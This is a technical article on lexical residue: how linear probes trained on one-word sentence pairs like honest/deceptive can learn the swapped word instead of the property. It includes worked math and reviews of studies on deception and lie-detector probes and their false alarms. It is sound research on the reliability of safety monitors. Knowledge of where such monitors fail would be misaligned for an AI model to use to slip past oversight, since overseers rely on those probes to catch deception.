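# Lexical residue in probes trained on one-word edits

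## Linear probes and sentence pairs that differ by one word

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the internal state of a neural network to predict some property of the network's input. Alain and Bengio introduced the technique on image-recognition networks. Others later applied it to language models, where researchers now use it to detect sentiment, truthfulness, deception and other properties. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, give the usual safety case for probes, which is that a model's stated reasoning does not always match the computation behind it, and that a probe takes a fraction of the compute needed to have a second model monitor the first.

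Many researchers train probes on pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, where one sentence has the property being probed and the other does not. But the swapped word also leaves its own trace in the model's internal state, called lexical residue, and a probe can learn this trace instead of the property.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Language models read text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading concepts out of a model's internals, "truthfulness" is split into the tokens "truth", "ful" and "ness". Each token in the vocabulary has a token embedding, a fixed vector (an ordered list of numbers, often thousands long) that the model looks up before it takes any context into account. The word "honest" therefore has the same embedding in "an honest clerk" as in "an honest mistake".

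Context comes in through the layers, a stack of processing steps that the model applies one after another. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, and *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) gives its starting value as the token embedding. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, writes each layer as two additions to that vector, leaving out a normalising step. With hᵢ for the running vector at position i:

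h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + attention(h₁ … hᵢ)

new hᵢ = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network, processes each position separately. Both add to the vector instead of overwriting it, so whatever one layer writes is still in the sum when the next layer starts.

An activation is the running vector at one token position after one layer. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers, so a ten-token sentence yields 260 activations, and the researcher has to choose which ones to give the probe. The reading position is the token whose activation the probe takes as input.

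Papers differ in which token's activations they read. *Representation Engineering* reads the last token of the prompt by default, but also tries the token that names the concept. On a task about which of two situations is more pleasant, the token "happiness" worked well in the middle layers, and the last token worked well in the middle and later layers. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, read the full stop at the end of a statement, because in one of their models they found that the activations there and at the last word had a large influence on whether the model labelled the statement true. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, read the emotional adjective itself.

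### Two ways to get a direction

A linear probe scores an activation by its dot product with a vector called the probe direction. The dot product is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A high score means the property is probably present. Training a probe therefore means finding a good direction, and researchers mostly do this in one of two ways.

The simpler way needs only averages. For each pair of examples, take the activation for the member with the property, a⁺, and subtract the activation for the member without it, a⁻, at the same layer and position. The result is the activation difference. Then average over all n pairs:

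d = (1/n) Σ (a⁺ᵢ − a⁻ᵢ) = (mean of all a⁺) − (mean of all a⁻)

The two sides are equal because the order of averaging and subtracting makes no difference, which is why papers use both terms, "mean difference" and "difference of means". The simplest version of the method uses a single pair. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* subtracts the activations for a prompt about hate from those for a prompt about love and adds the result back into the model to change its output. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, average over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise in the direction.

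The other way is logistic regression. It turns an activation a into a probability that the property is present,

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)),

and a training procedure adjusts the weight vector w and the number b until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The weights w are then the probe direction, as in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). Logistic regression does not subtract one member of a pair from the other. It treats every sentence as a separate example with its own label.

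Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Tigges and colleagues fitted sentiment directions with both methods on adjectives in film-review sentences. In the first layer of GPT2-small, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 99.1%, while a random direction had a similarity of 0.5% with either of them.

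Close agreement is common but not guaranteed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average similarities for compassion of 0.99 on a Llama model and 0.98 on a Qwen model. For honesty, the averages were 0.94 on Llama and 0.80 on Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

A toy case shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and the average deceptive activation differed from the average honest one by (2, 1). Within each group, the first coordinate has variance 4 across sentences and the second has variance 1. The difference of means is (2, 1). The least-squares probe, a close relative of logistic regression, divides each entry by its variance to give noisy coordinates less weight, which yields (0.5, 1). The cosine similarity of the two directions is 0.8.

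Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, call the difference of means the *pattern* and the probe the *filter*, terms borrowed from neuroimaging. The pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, and the filter is the direction along which the concept is easiest to read. The two coincide only when the activations vary equally in every direction. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) makes a similar distinction between a boundary that separates two classes and a shift that carries one member of a pair onto the other. Marks and Tegmark add that logistic regression can miss the true direction of a concept when a second feature varies in the data and its direction is not perpendicular to the concept's, because the fitted probe tilts away from the second feature. This tilt can help with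 detection, but it is a drawback when the goal is to learn how the model itself represents the concept.

The standard measure of how well a probe detects something is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.0. If two deceptive sentences score 3 and 1 and two honest ones score 2 and 0, the deceptive sentence scores higher in three of the four pairs of one deceptive and one honest sentence, so the AUROC is 0.75. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC to accuracy because accuracy depends on a cut-off score, and the scores of a difference-of-means probe and a logistic regression are on different scales.

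### Why researchers change only one word

A probe can use any difference between the positive and negative examples. If the honest statements come from encyclopaedias and the deceptive ones from transcripts of fraud trials, a probe can do very well by recognising courtroom prose. Marks and Tegmark recount that earlier probes for truthfulness failed on statements containing the word "not", which suggested to them that the probes had picked up features that were only correlated with truth in the training data.

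Pairs of matched sentences are the usual remedy, and the tightest match changes one word only. Take these two:

- The clerk was honest about the sale.
- The clerk was deceptive about the sale.

The intended property is what the researcher wants the probe to detect, which here is deception. The first sentence has the negative label and the second the positive one. The two sentences form a one-word pair, and the swapped words are "honest" and "deceptive".

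Both sentences concern a clerk and a sale, have seven words, and share the same grammar. Subtracting one sentence's activations from the other's removes whatever these shared features contribute equally to both. At the first three words, the difference is zero at every layer, because attention draws only on the current and earlier positions and the text through "was" is identical. The difference can first become non-zero at the swapped word.

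Logistic regression also benefits, although it does no subtraction. The clerk and the sale each occur once under each label, so neither helps predict the label.

The two sentences align slightly less well in tokens than in words. A tokenizer may keep "honest" whole but split "deceptive" into two tokens, which shifts every later word in the second sentence by one position. Researchers who probe the end of the sentence avoid this by counting back from the last token.

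In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) built a system in which a language model constructs probes on request. They instruct the model to use 25 pairs of sentences, identical apart from the token that bears the concept, "so that the activation difference isolates the concept". Their example for gender is "The doctor said she would call back", paired with the same sentence using "he". They also ask for varied sentence structures and professions, so that the direction does not depend on one kind of sentence. The sentences keep "she" and "he", and the probe reads the activation at the pronoun.

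Panickssery and colleagues make a similar case for their pairs, which differ by one token. Both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, followed by A in one and B in the other, and one of these letters stands for the behaviour under study. They write that changing only the letter isolates the representation of the behaviour while "canceling out other confounding variables".

Three more word pairs fit the same slot in the clerk sentence, namely truthful/lying, frank/devious and sincere/fraudulent. Each replaces a word for honesty with a word for deception and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. Truthful/lying also changes the grammar slightly, though, because "lying" is a verb form and the other words are adjectives, and few people would naturally call a clerk "fraudulent about the sale".

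### The word changes whenever the property does

Subtraction removes only what the two sentences share, so the effect of the swapped word remains. Bajwa and Poesio faced this problem with their training data for deception, which uses two system prompts (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation). One tells the model that it is an honest AI assistant, and the other that it is a deceptive one. The same true statement, with its last five words cut off, follows each prompt. They let the probe read only the statement, reasoning that the word "honest" or "deceptive" in the prompt would make detection trivial. The probe therefore never reads the label word itself, but attention can still carry information about that word forward to the tokens the probe does read.

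Other researchers have found the word itself reflected in the activations without looking for it. When Marks and Tegmark took activations at the last word of a statement instead of the full stop after it, the main variation was sometimes the word itself: statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations at the answer letter could always be separated into A and B, whatever the behaviour. Because A can stand for a behaviour in one question and for its opposite in the next, a researcher can check whether their activations also separate by behaviour. The labels of "deceptive" and "honest" can't be swapped in this way, because each word's meaning ties it to one label.

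A high probe score is weak evidence by itself, because probes can reach high accuracy by memorising which word types go with which labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes this problem as well known. Hewitt and Liang's control task tests for it by giving each word type a random label and measuring how well a probe learns those labels. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies models that receive conflicting instructions from the system prompt and the user, makes a related comparison with a classifier that sees only surface features of the input. The best probe peaked at 0.97, but the surface classifier scored only 17 points lower, so the probe's margin was much smaller than a comparison with chance would suggest.

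The problem is worse for the clerk sentences, because every positive sentence contains "deceptive" and no negative sentence does. Adding more pairs of the same kind, such as replacing the clerk with a surgeon and the sale with an operation, would not help. Even a thousand such pairs would include no sentence that has the word without the property, or the property without the word. A probe that detects deception and a probe that detects the word "deceptive" would therefore both score an AUROC of 1.0 on this dataset.

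## What counts as lexical residue and what does not

We can split the activation difference into parts and decide which belong to deception and which to the words. This helps distinguish a probe for deception from a probe for the word "deceptive".

### Four terms in the activation difference

Let k number the word pairs: honest/deceptive is 1, truthful/lying is 2, frank/devious is 3 and sincere/fraudulent is 4. Let n number the sentences that the words go into, such as the one about the clerk and the sale or one about a surgeon and an operation. At a fixed layer and reading position, the activation difference is

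d(k,n) = p + s + r(k) + e(k,n)

Each term is a vector with as many entries as an activation.

The term p stands for the intended property, the change that comes from describing deception instead of honesty, whatever the wording. The same p should appear between "The clerk told the buyer about the flood damage" and "The clerk hid the flood damage from the buyer", neither of which contains any of the eight swapped words.

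The shared residue, s, is whatever else the four words for deception have in common that the four words for honesty lack. For example, all four deception words express blame, while the honesty words mostly express praise. A probe that has learned to detect blame would also respond to "The clerk was cruel to the customer".

The word-specific residue, r(k), is found in only one pair. For example, "lying" can also mean lying down, "Frank" is also a man's name, and "fraudulent" often appears next to insurance claims and court cases.

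The remainder is sentence noise, e(k,n). For example, "deceptive" suggests a swindle when it describes a clerk at a sale and a cover-up when it describes a surgeon, but neither association carries over to other sentences that contain the word.

Lexical residue is s + r(k), the part of the difference that depends on which words the researcher swapped and not on deception.

An invented example shows how much damage lexical residue can do. Suppose activations had three coordinates, which rise with deception, blame and talk of courts respectively. For sincere/fraudulent, let p = (2, 0, 0), s = (0, 1, 0) and r(4) = (0, 0, 3). Over many sentences the noise averages out, and the difference of means is (2, 1, 3), whose cosine similarity with p is 2/√14, or about 0.53. A probe with this direction gives a score of 4 to a sentence that describes a deception in neutral words, with activation (2, 0, 0),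 and a score of 6 to an innocent report of a trial, with activation (0, 0, 2).

By convention, e(k,n) averages to zero over sentences for each word pair, and r(k) averages to zero over all the word pairs the researcher might have chosen. These conventions do not separate p from s. Adding any vector v to p and subtracting it from s leaves every activation difference unchanged, so no number of one-word pairs of this kind can separate the two. Averaging over many word pairs shrinks r(k) but not s. To separate p from s, the researcher has to use sentences of another kind and decide what the property is.

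### Which property p stands for

The sentence "The clerk was deceptive about the sale" may be true, and a model that reads it is not deceiving anyone. The property in the clerk sentences is only that they describe someone as deceiving. Someone who wants to monitor a model for lies cares about the model's own behaviour.

Published work on probes also blurs these properties. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluated eight earlier probes on role-played characters whose statements go against the facts. It notes that some developers present a probe as a deception detector when it was effectively trained as a lie detector. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes a related point about probes trained to tell an honest instruction from a deceptive one, whose label is really "the instruction was deceptive". In one control, the probes read activations over inserted responses that gave no answer,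 so the responses did not differ in whether they were lies, but the probes could still tell which instruction had come before.

This kind of error lies in p. A probe with no lexical residue can detect exactly what its labels marked, and that may still not be what its developer wanted.

### A measured counterpart

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured a similar split for grammar. They took words that occur both as nouns and as verbs, such as "walk", and divided the activation at the word into parts for the word itself, its class (noun or verb), the combination of the two ("walk" as a verb) and the context. They did the same for nouns used as subjects and as objects. Across six models, the word accounted for 19–38% of the variation in a token's activation, the class for 1–3%, the combination for 2–8%, and the context for the remaining 56–72%.

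Part of speech stands in for the intended property here, and its share is many times smaller than the word's. The comparison is loose, because part of speech is a different kind of property from deception and the largest of the six models has 1.4 billion parameters. Still, it suggests that a small property signal next to a large word signal is normal.

Houghton and colleagues could separate word from class only because every word they used occurs in both classes. The clerk sentences lack this overlap because "deceptive" appears only in the positive class.

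They also removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, then trained a separate probe for each word. These probes could still distinguish each word's noun uses from its verb uses, with 94% accuracy in the largest Pythia model, against 50% for shuffled labels. So part of what the model encodes about the class is particular to each word. If deception behaves the same way, the model encodes it somewhat differently in "devious" and "fraudulent". The four-term equation has only one p for all words, so it counts the word-specific part as r(k). Word-specific residue may therefore contain real information about the property, though a probe that relies on it will transfer poorly to other words.

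### Sentence noise and memorised sentences

Averaging over more sentences reduces sentence noise. If e(k,n) has a standard deviation of 1 in some coordinate and the sentences are independent, the average over 25 sentences has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the average over 2,500 has 0.02. Averaging does not reduce lexical residue, because it is the same in every sentence that uses the word pair. This calculation assumes varied sentences. If all 2,500 are about clerks and sales, whatever that topic adds to the difference also remains in the average.

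Noise of this sort also differs from systematic mismatches between the positive and negative texts. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on building contrasting prompts automatically, lists mismatches in length, syntax, lexical overlap, answer format and task framing. One-word pairs remove most of these by design.

Memorising the training sentences is a separate failure from lexical residue. A logistic regression over activations with 2,000 entries can fit almost any labelling of fifty sentences, even a random one. It can do this by relying on chance features of those sentences, and it then does badly on new ones.

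A probe that has learned the word "deceptive" keeps an AUROC of 1.0 on a thousand new sentences that each contain "honest" or "deceptive". The usual precaution of testing on sentences absent from training therefore detects memorised sentences but not lexical residue. Hewitt and Liang's control task addresses the problem more closely, but it does not show whether a given probe relies on the word "deceptive" or on the concept of deception.

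### When the word supplies the property

Changing "I loved the film" to "I hated the film" makes the sentiment negative. A sentiment probe that ignored the word "hated" would be a poor one, so the word's contribution does not seem to be a confound.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label. Even "amazing" should not predict a positive review, because it can be negated or used metaphorically or sarcastically, and a competent reader considers the whole sentence. They concede that using "amazing" is sensible if the aim is only to classify reviews accurately.

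They also work out the effect of biased data collection. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative examples at first, and the collector discards a fraction r of the negative examples that contain it. The positive share of the remaining examples with the word is then 1/(2 − r), which is one half when r = 0, two thirds when r = 0.5, and 1 when r = 1. Collecting more data the same way estimates this share more precisely but doesn't change it. In the clerk sentences, r = 1 for the word "deceptive".

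*Whether, Not Which* (2026), a paper on how language models process emotion, makes a similar argument about probes. It compares a probe tested only on text with explicit emotion words to a depression screener that catches only patients who say "I am depressed". If a finding disappears when the emotion words are removed, it describes keyword detection.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replies to Gardner and colleagues with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Suppose both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Some reviewers may dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein also shows that the rule against informative words is hard to satisfy. In his toy grammar, the adjective and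 the verb phrase before it ("was" or "wasn't") are both uninformative about the label only if exactly half of the positive sentences and exactly half of the negative ones contain a negation. Real text almost never meets that condition. He concludes that deciding which correlations are spurious takes knowledge of the task.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, sort features by necessity and sufficiency. A word's necessity is how likely the label is to change if another word replaces it, and its sufficiency is how likely it is to produce the label when added to an example that lacks both. A director's name in a film review has low values for both, so a classifier should ignore it. "Not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient, so a classifier should use it together with the rest of the sentence. When Joshi and colleagues removed a necessary feature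 from a model's internal representation, performance fell significantly. By the same reasoning, removing everything connected with "hated" from a sentiment probe would probably remove some real sentiment too.

*UNMASK* (2026) lists ten leading features of a sentiment classifier for short film-review sentences, each written as a test for certain words. One checks for "terrific", "perfect", "stellar" and a few others, and another for "awful", "horrible" and "terrible". Under Eisenstein's argument, these features would be acceptable as facts about English vocabulary, but Gardner and colleagues would call them shortcuts.

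Much of the disagreement depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A probe that only sorts film reviews can rely on the word "hated". A claim that the model represents how the reviewer feels needs more evidence, because "I asked for my money back" expresses the same feeling without that word. The four-term definition assigns the dislike that "hated" expresses to p and counts only the word's other properties, such as its frequency and bluntness, as residue. That residue may be small, so calling the word's whole contribution a confound goes too far. The critics have a stronger case with deception, because people often describe deceit without using any word for it.

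A probe can also learn too narrow a signal when the edited word is a legitimate sign of the concept. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) studied training sets in which people edit an example just enough to flip its label. If the edits change only some of the meaningful words, a model can learn to rely on those alone. For instance, if every edit inserts a negation, the model ends up relying only on negation. A thousand pairs that differ only in the words "honest" and "deceptive" have the same problem. The word "deceptive" is a fair sign of deception, but the pairs don't train the probe to detect any other sign.

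### Hard cases

The definition should clearly classify cases where a word appears without the property it names, or the property appears without the word. The table assumes a deception probe that works perfectly and a word probe that responds only to the words it was trained on. The word probe's positive words are "deceptive" and "crooked", and "honest" is a negative one.

| Sentence | Deception probe | Word probe |
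|---|---|---|
| The clerk was not deceptive about the sale. | Low | High |
| The word "deceptive" has nine letters. | Low | High |
| How honest of the clerk, to sell the same car twice. | High | Low |
| The clerk was crooked. | High | High |
| The picture was crooked. | Low | High |

**Negation.** A deception probe should give "The clerk was not deceptive" a low score, though perhaps not as low as "The clerk was honest", since a denial can raise the suspicion it denies. No probe that adds up a fixed score for each word can handle negation in general. Let D, H and N be the scores for "deceptive", "honest" and "not", and let t be the cut-off minus the total score of the other words. To classify "deceptive" and "honest" correctly without negation, the probe needs D above t and H below it, so D must be greater than H. To classify "not deceptive" and "not honest" correctly, it needs D + N below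 t and H + N above it, so D must be less than H, which is a contradiction. A linear probe that gets all four right must therefore rely on something the model has already computed from the combination of words.

The sentence "The word 'deceptive' has nine letters" mentions the word without describing deception, so p is absent. A deception probe should score it about the same as "The word 'relative' has eight letters". If the sentence with "deceptive" consistently scores higher, lexical residue is the most likely reason. Researchers test trained probes with both negation and mention.

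**Irony.** Here the clerk is the deceiver, while the speaker means the opposite of "honest" and expects the listener to notice. A probe for sentences that describe deception should score the sentence high, and a probe for speakers who deceive should score it low. If the model misses the irony, a deception probe would give a low score because the model misread the sentence, not because of lexical residue. Experiments with sarcasm have mostly tested whether probes detect deception by the speaker. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence behind claims of human-like misalignment, tested published deception probes on sarcastic answers and on deceptive lines that a model was only reciting or translating. The probes often raised false alarms, which suggests that they respond to surface cues, but the tests did not isolate the effect of particular words.

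A probe for the word "crooked" has to treat "the clerk was crooked" and "the picture was crooked" alike, while a deception probe has to separate them. The noun comes before "crooked" in both sentences, so the model has the information it needs to choose a sense by the time it reaches the adjective. We can measure how much of the activation at "crooked" reflects the sense and how much reflects the word.

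### Same word against same meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, made this measurement for 407 nouns and verbs with more than one sense, such as "bank". They wanted to understand why many neurons, the single entries of the vector inside an MLP, respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts to store than neurons to store them in. Ait Hou and Hwa suspected that some of this overlap arises because the same word appears in different contexts.

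They used a two-by-two design in which pairs of sentences contained either the same word or different words, with either the same meaning or different meanings. The informative comparison is between a pair that uses "bank" for money and "bank" of a river (same word, different meaning) and a pair that uses synonyms (different words, same meaning). For each pair, they compared the neurons' activations at the target word, mainly by cosine similarity.

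In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. Ait Hou and Hwa also express the gap as a fraction of the full range:

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − neither the same)

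A positive R means word form matters more than meaning. R stayed above zero at every layer of every model, and in GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

They argue that the effect is not just inherited from the token embeddings, where R is already roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The evidence for this is thin, because in GPT-2 R is only 0.02 higher in the first layer than in the embeddings, and it is lower in every later layer than in the embeddings. The numbers fit a simpler account, in which the embedding supplies the word's identity and the layers gradually dilute it.

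Ait Hou and Hwa then looked for the activation directions that encode a word's identity. For 62 words, they subtracted the average activation of a synonym from that of the word, then used principal component analysis to find the main directions of variation in these differences. In this part of the study, they tested only GPT-2 and Pythia-1B, removing 20 of these directions, or at most 1% of the dimensions. They report that this cut the gap between the same-word and same-meaning conditions by 37–51%, but their detailed results show that these percentages describe the fall in R. The gap itself shrank from 0.119 to 0.047 in GPT-2 (61%) and from 0.097 to 0.033 in Pythia-1B (66%). Removing 50 directions reversed the gap.

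The similarity changes in those results are inconsistent with the smaller gap. Same-word similarity rises slightly after the removal and synonym similarity falls, which would widen the gap. The figures match a smaller gap only if both signs are reversed.

The study measured overlap between neurons, not probes. It does not show how much of a deception probe's score comes from the word, and its words are ambiguous nouns and verbs rather than opposites like "honest" and "deceptive". In a small side check, Ait Hou and Hwa trained logistic regressions on groups of neurons. Using neurons that respond alike to both senses of a word, the regressions identified the word about 85% of the time but its sense only 42% of the time, which is close to guessing. A classifier can evidently identify a word well with almost no information about its meaning in context.

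*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable test on whole sentences, using newer models that include Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Each test case had three sentences: an original, a paraphrase in other words, and a near-copy with a changed meaning. A layer passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the near-copy. Failures were less common in later layers but occurred at every depth. Even models trained specifically to measure similarity of meaning struggled when the near-copy changed only an attribute such as colour or size. Swapping "honest" for "deceptive" is a change of that kind.

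## How the swapped word enters the activations at its own position

The two sentences in a one-word pair first differ at the swapped word, so lexical residue begins there. Some of it comes directly from the token embeddings, and the layers then add more.

### The embedding term

Because each layer adds to the running vector, the activation at the swapped word after L layers is a sum,

a = E(w) + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_L

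where E(w) is the token embedding of the word w, and c₁ to c_L are the vectors that the layers added at that position, attention and MLP together. Let w⁺ be the word in the positive sentence, such as "deceptive", and w⁻ the word in the negative one, such as "honest". Subtracting the negative activation from the positive one gives

d = [E(w⁺) − E(w⁻)] + [c₁⁺ − c₁⁻] + … + [c_L⁺ − c_L⁻]

The first bracket is the embedding term. Token embeddings do not depend on context, so this term is the same vector whether the sentence is about a clerk, a surgeon or an estate agent. It therefore keeps its full length in the difference of means, no matter how many sentences the researcher collects.

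This holds only if the sentences use the same two tokens, not just the same two words. Many tokenizers assign different tokens, with different embeddings, to "Honest" at the start of a sentence and "honest" in the middle of one. Houghton and colleagues treated "walk" and "walking" as separate items for a similar reason. If they had pooled the two, the embeddings could have separated noun uses from verb uses before the model had processed any context.

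The formula varies slightly between models. GPT-2 also adds a vector for each position, but the swapped word is at the same position in both sentences, so that vector cancels. Gemma multiplies every token embedding by a constant, which lengthens the embedding term without changing its direction. BERT rescales the running vector after every addition, so its embedding term shrinks or grows a little differently in each sentence, and the sum above is only approximate.

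What each layer adds also depends on the swapped word. The two sentences are identical before that word, but attention weights each earlier token by comparing it with the current one, so "honest" and "deceptive" can draw different mixtures from the same three words, "The clerk was". The MLP's input then contains information about the swapped word, so its output differs too. Some of these differences recur in every sentence with the same word pair, so averaging doesn't remove them either.

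The embedding term thus accounts for only some of the lexical residue, and part of the term is not residue. The embeddings of "honest" and "deceptive" probably differ partly in meaning, and the four-term equation assigns that part of the difference to the property, p. The rest belongs to the shared residue, s, or the word-specific residue, r(k). The embedding term adds nothing to the sentence noise, e(k,n), because it is the same in every sentence.

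Before the first layer, the activation difference is only the embedding term. A probe applied to the swapped word at that point gives "deceptive" the same score in "The clerk was deceptive" and "The clerk was not deceptive".

### A worked example

Suppose the embedding term has length 4 at some layer, and the intended property adds a component of length 2 at right angles to it. Each sentence also adds noise of length 10, in an unrelated direction each time. In any single pair, the noise is by far the largest part of the activation difference.

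Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the squared lengths of the noise vectors add up. The sum of n of them has a length of about 10√n, and their average has a length of about 10/√n, which is 0.71 for 200 sentences. The mean difference then has length √(4² + 2² + 0.71²) = 4.53. Its cosine similarity is 4/4.53 = 0.88 with the embedding term and 2/4.53 = 0.44 with the property.

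| Sentences | Length of averaged noise | Cosine with embedding term | Cosine with property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 200 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 20,000 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

Using 200 sentences instead of one makes the direction much cleaner, but increasing the number to 20,000 makes almost no further difference. The direction's cosine with the property never rises above 2/√20, or 0.45, and the rest of the direction comes mostly from the swapped word.

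This direction still separates the pairs almost perfectly. The embedding term adds about 3.5 to the score gap within each pair, and the property adds about 0.9. If activations have 2,000 entries, noise of length 10 typically has a component of 10/√2000, or 0.22, along any fixed direction. The positive sentence therefore scores about 4.4 higher than its partner, give or take 0.2, in all 200 training pairs and in new sentences that use the same two words.

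The word's component is twice as long as the property's, and the probe direction also has twice as large a component along the word as along the property. The word therefore moves the score four times as much as the property does.

Logistic regression can do worse than the difference of means. All the positive activations contain the same E(w⁺), so the word's contribution varies little within a class. The property may vary more, because some sentences make the deception plainer than others. Suppose activations within each class have a variance of 0.05 along the embedding term and 1 along the property. The least-squares probe divides each entry of the difference of means by its variance, giving the word a weight of 4/0.05 = 80 and the property a weight of 2/1 = 2. Its cosine similarity with the property is about 0.025. These numbers are extreme, but the probe tilts further toward the word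 than the difference of means does whenever the word varies less within each class than the property.

The most important assumption in the example is that the property is at a right angle to the embedding term. If the angle is 60 degrees instead and the lengths are unchanged, the mean difference has a cosine of 0.94 with the embedding term and 0.75 with the property. So a probe direction can lie close to the embedding term and still track the property fairly well, provided the embeddings already encode some of it.

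Houghton and colleagues measured this angle for grammar by projecting their word vectors onto the direction that separates nouns from verbs. At the deepest layer, 0.35% to 0.67% of the word vectors' squared length lay along that direction, a cosine of roughly 0.06 to 0.08. This was 3.9 to 13 times the overlap expected by chance, but the word vectors were still close to perpendicular to the direction. We should expect more overlap for "deceptive", because its meaning, unlike that of "walk", ties it to one class.

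### How long the word stays readable

The embedding term is in the sum at every layer, but its share of the activation difference can change. Suppose that ten layers later the property component has grown from 2 to 8 and everything else is the same. The cosines swap almost exactly, to 0.45 with the embedding term and 0.89 with the property. A layer can also add a vector that cancels part of the embedding term. Because the formula allows both, how much of the word is left at a given depth has to be measured.

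In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on 25 models, from BERT Base (110 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion). They fed in sentences from grammatically annotated collections in six languages and took the activation at each word's last token. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the word's base form, so "walk" and "walked" had the same label. The English collection contains 54,816 words with 7,848 different base forms.

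For English, the probes' accuracy at identifying the word itself started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth in every model family. It fell fastest in models like BERT and slowest in large models that generate text, such as Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The drop was largest in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25, while accuracy for Russian and Chinese was still 0.6 to 0.8 in the later layers. By contrast, probes identified English grammatical endings, such as those for plural or past tense, with an accuracy of 0.9 to 1.0 at nearly all depths.

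Even the Turkish figure implies that the activations retain a good deal of information about the word. The Turkish collection has 3,776 base forms, so a uniform guess would be right about 0.03% of the time. A probe on one-word pairs has a much easier task, because it only has to tell "honest" from "deceptive", so low accuracy at naming one word among thousands does not imply low accuracy on these pairs.

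Li and Subramani also ran Hewitt and Liang's control task, and the probes learned the random labels about as well as the real base forms at all depths. They conclude that the high early accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations rather than an organised representation of vocabulary. The control result would be a serious objection to the claim that models group "walk" with "walked", but it comes close to confirming lexical residue. A probe can attach a random label to a word only if the activation identifies the word, and a probe trained on one pair of swapped words can use the same information.

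Li and Subramani also trained the same probes on the output of the attention step alone. In the middle layers, those probes identified the base form with an accuracy of 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for probes trained on the running vector. This difference fits the idea that the running vector carries the word forward, because the running vector still contains the token's own embedding, while attention mixes in material from many tokens. The experiment does not show how much of the difference comes from the embedding, because the running vector also contains everything the MLPs have added.

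Rizwan and colleagues found a less regular pattern in their newer models. They trained one probe per layer on 50-token sequences of Wikipedia text, typically 3,000 of them. Each probe predicted the exact token at each position by applying a learned linear map to the activation and finding the closest entry in the model's token embedding table.

The token was easiest to read from the activations in the earliest layers and hardest in roughly the middle half of the network. It became somewhat easier to read in the later layers, then harder again near the end. Rizwan and colleagues therefore caution against assuming that activations shift smoothly from representing words to representing meanings as depth increases.

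In both studies, the word is easy to read in the early layers and harder to read by the middle layers. In one study it becomes easier to read again in the later layers, but Li and Subramani's averages show no comparable recovery. Several differences in design could explain this.

Unlike Li and Subramani's probe, the exact-token probe has to distinguish "walk" from "walked", so it can fail at a layer that keeps the two words close together. That would help explain why its accuracy drops further in the middle layers, though not why it later recovers.

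A difference in measurement better explains the recovery. Li and Subramani fitted a separate set of weights for every base form at every layer, so their probe could find the word however each layer represented it. Rizwan and colleagues compared the mapped activation with the original embeddings, so their result partly measures how easily one linear map can turn an activation back into an embedding. This could get easier in late layers. Gemma models, which their study included, use one table both to look up input tokens and to score candidates for the next token, so the activation has to move into that table's space towards the end. The explanation also fits the final drop, because by then the activation should point towards the next token instead of the current one. Neither study tested this.

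The choice of words and models also matters. Li and Subramani probed nouns, verbs and adjectives in English, while Rizwan and colleagues probed every token, including commas and "the". Li and Subramani also average their main curves over groups of models, which will flatten the trough if it falls at a different depth in each model.

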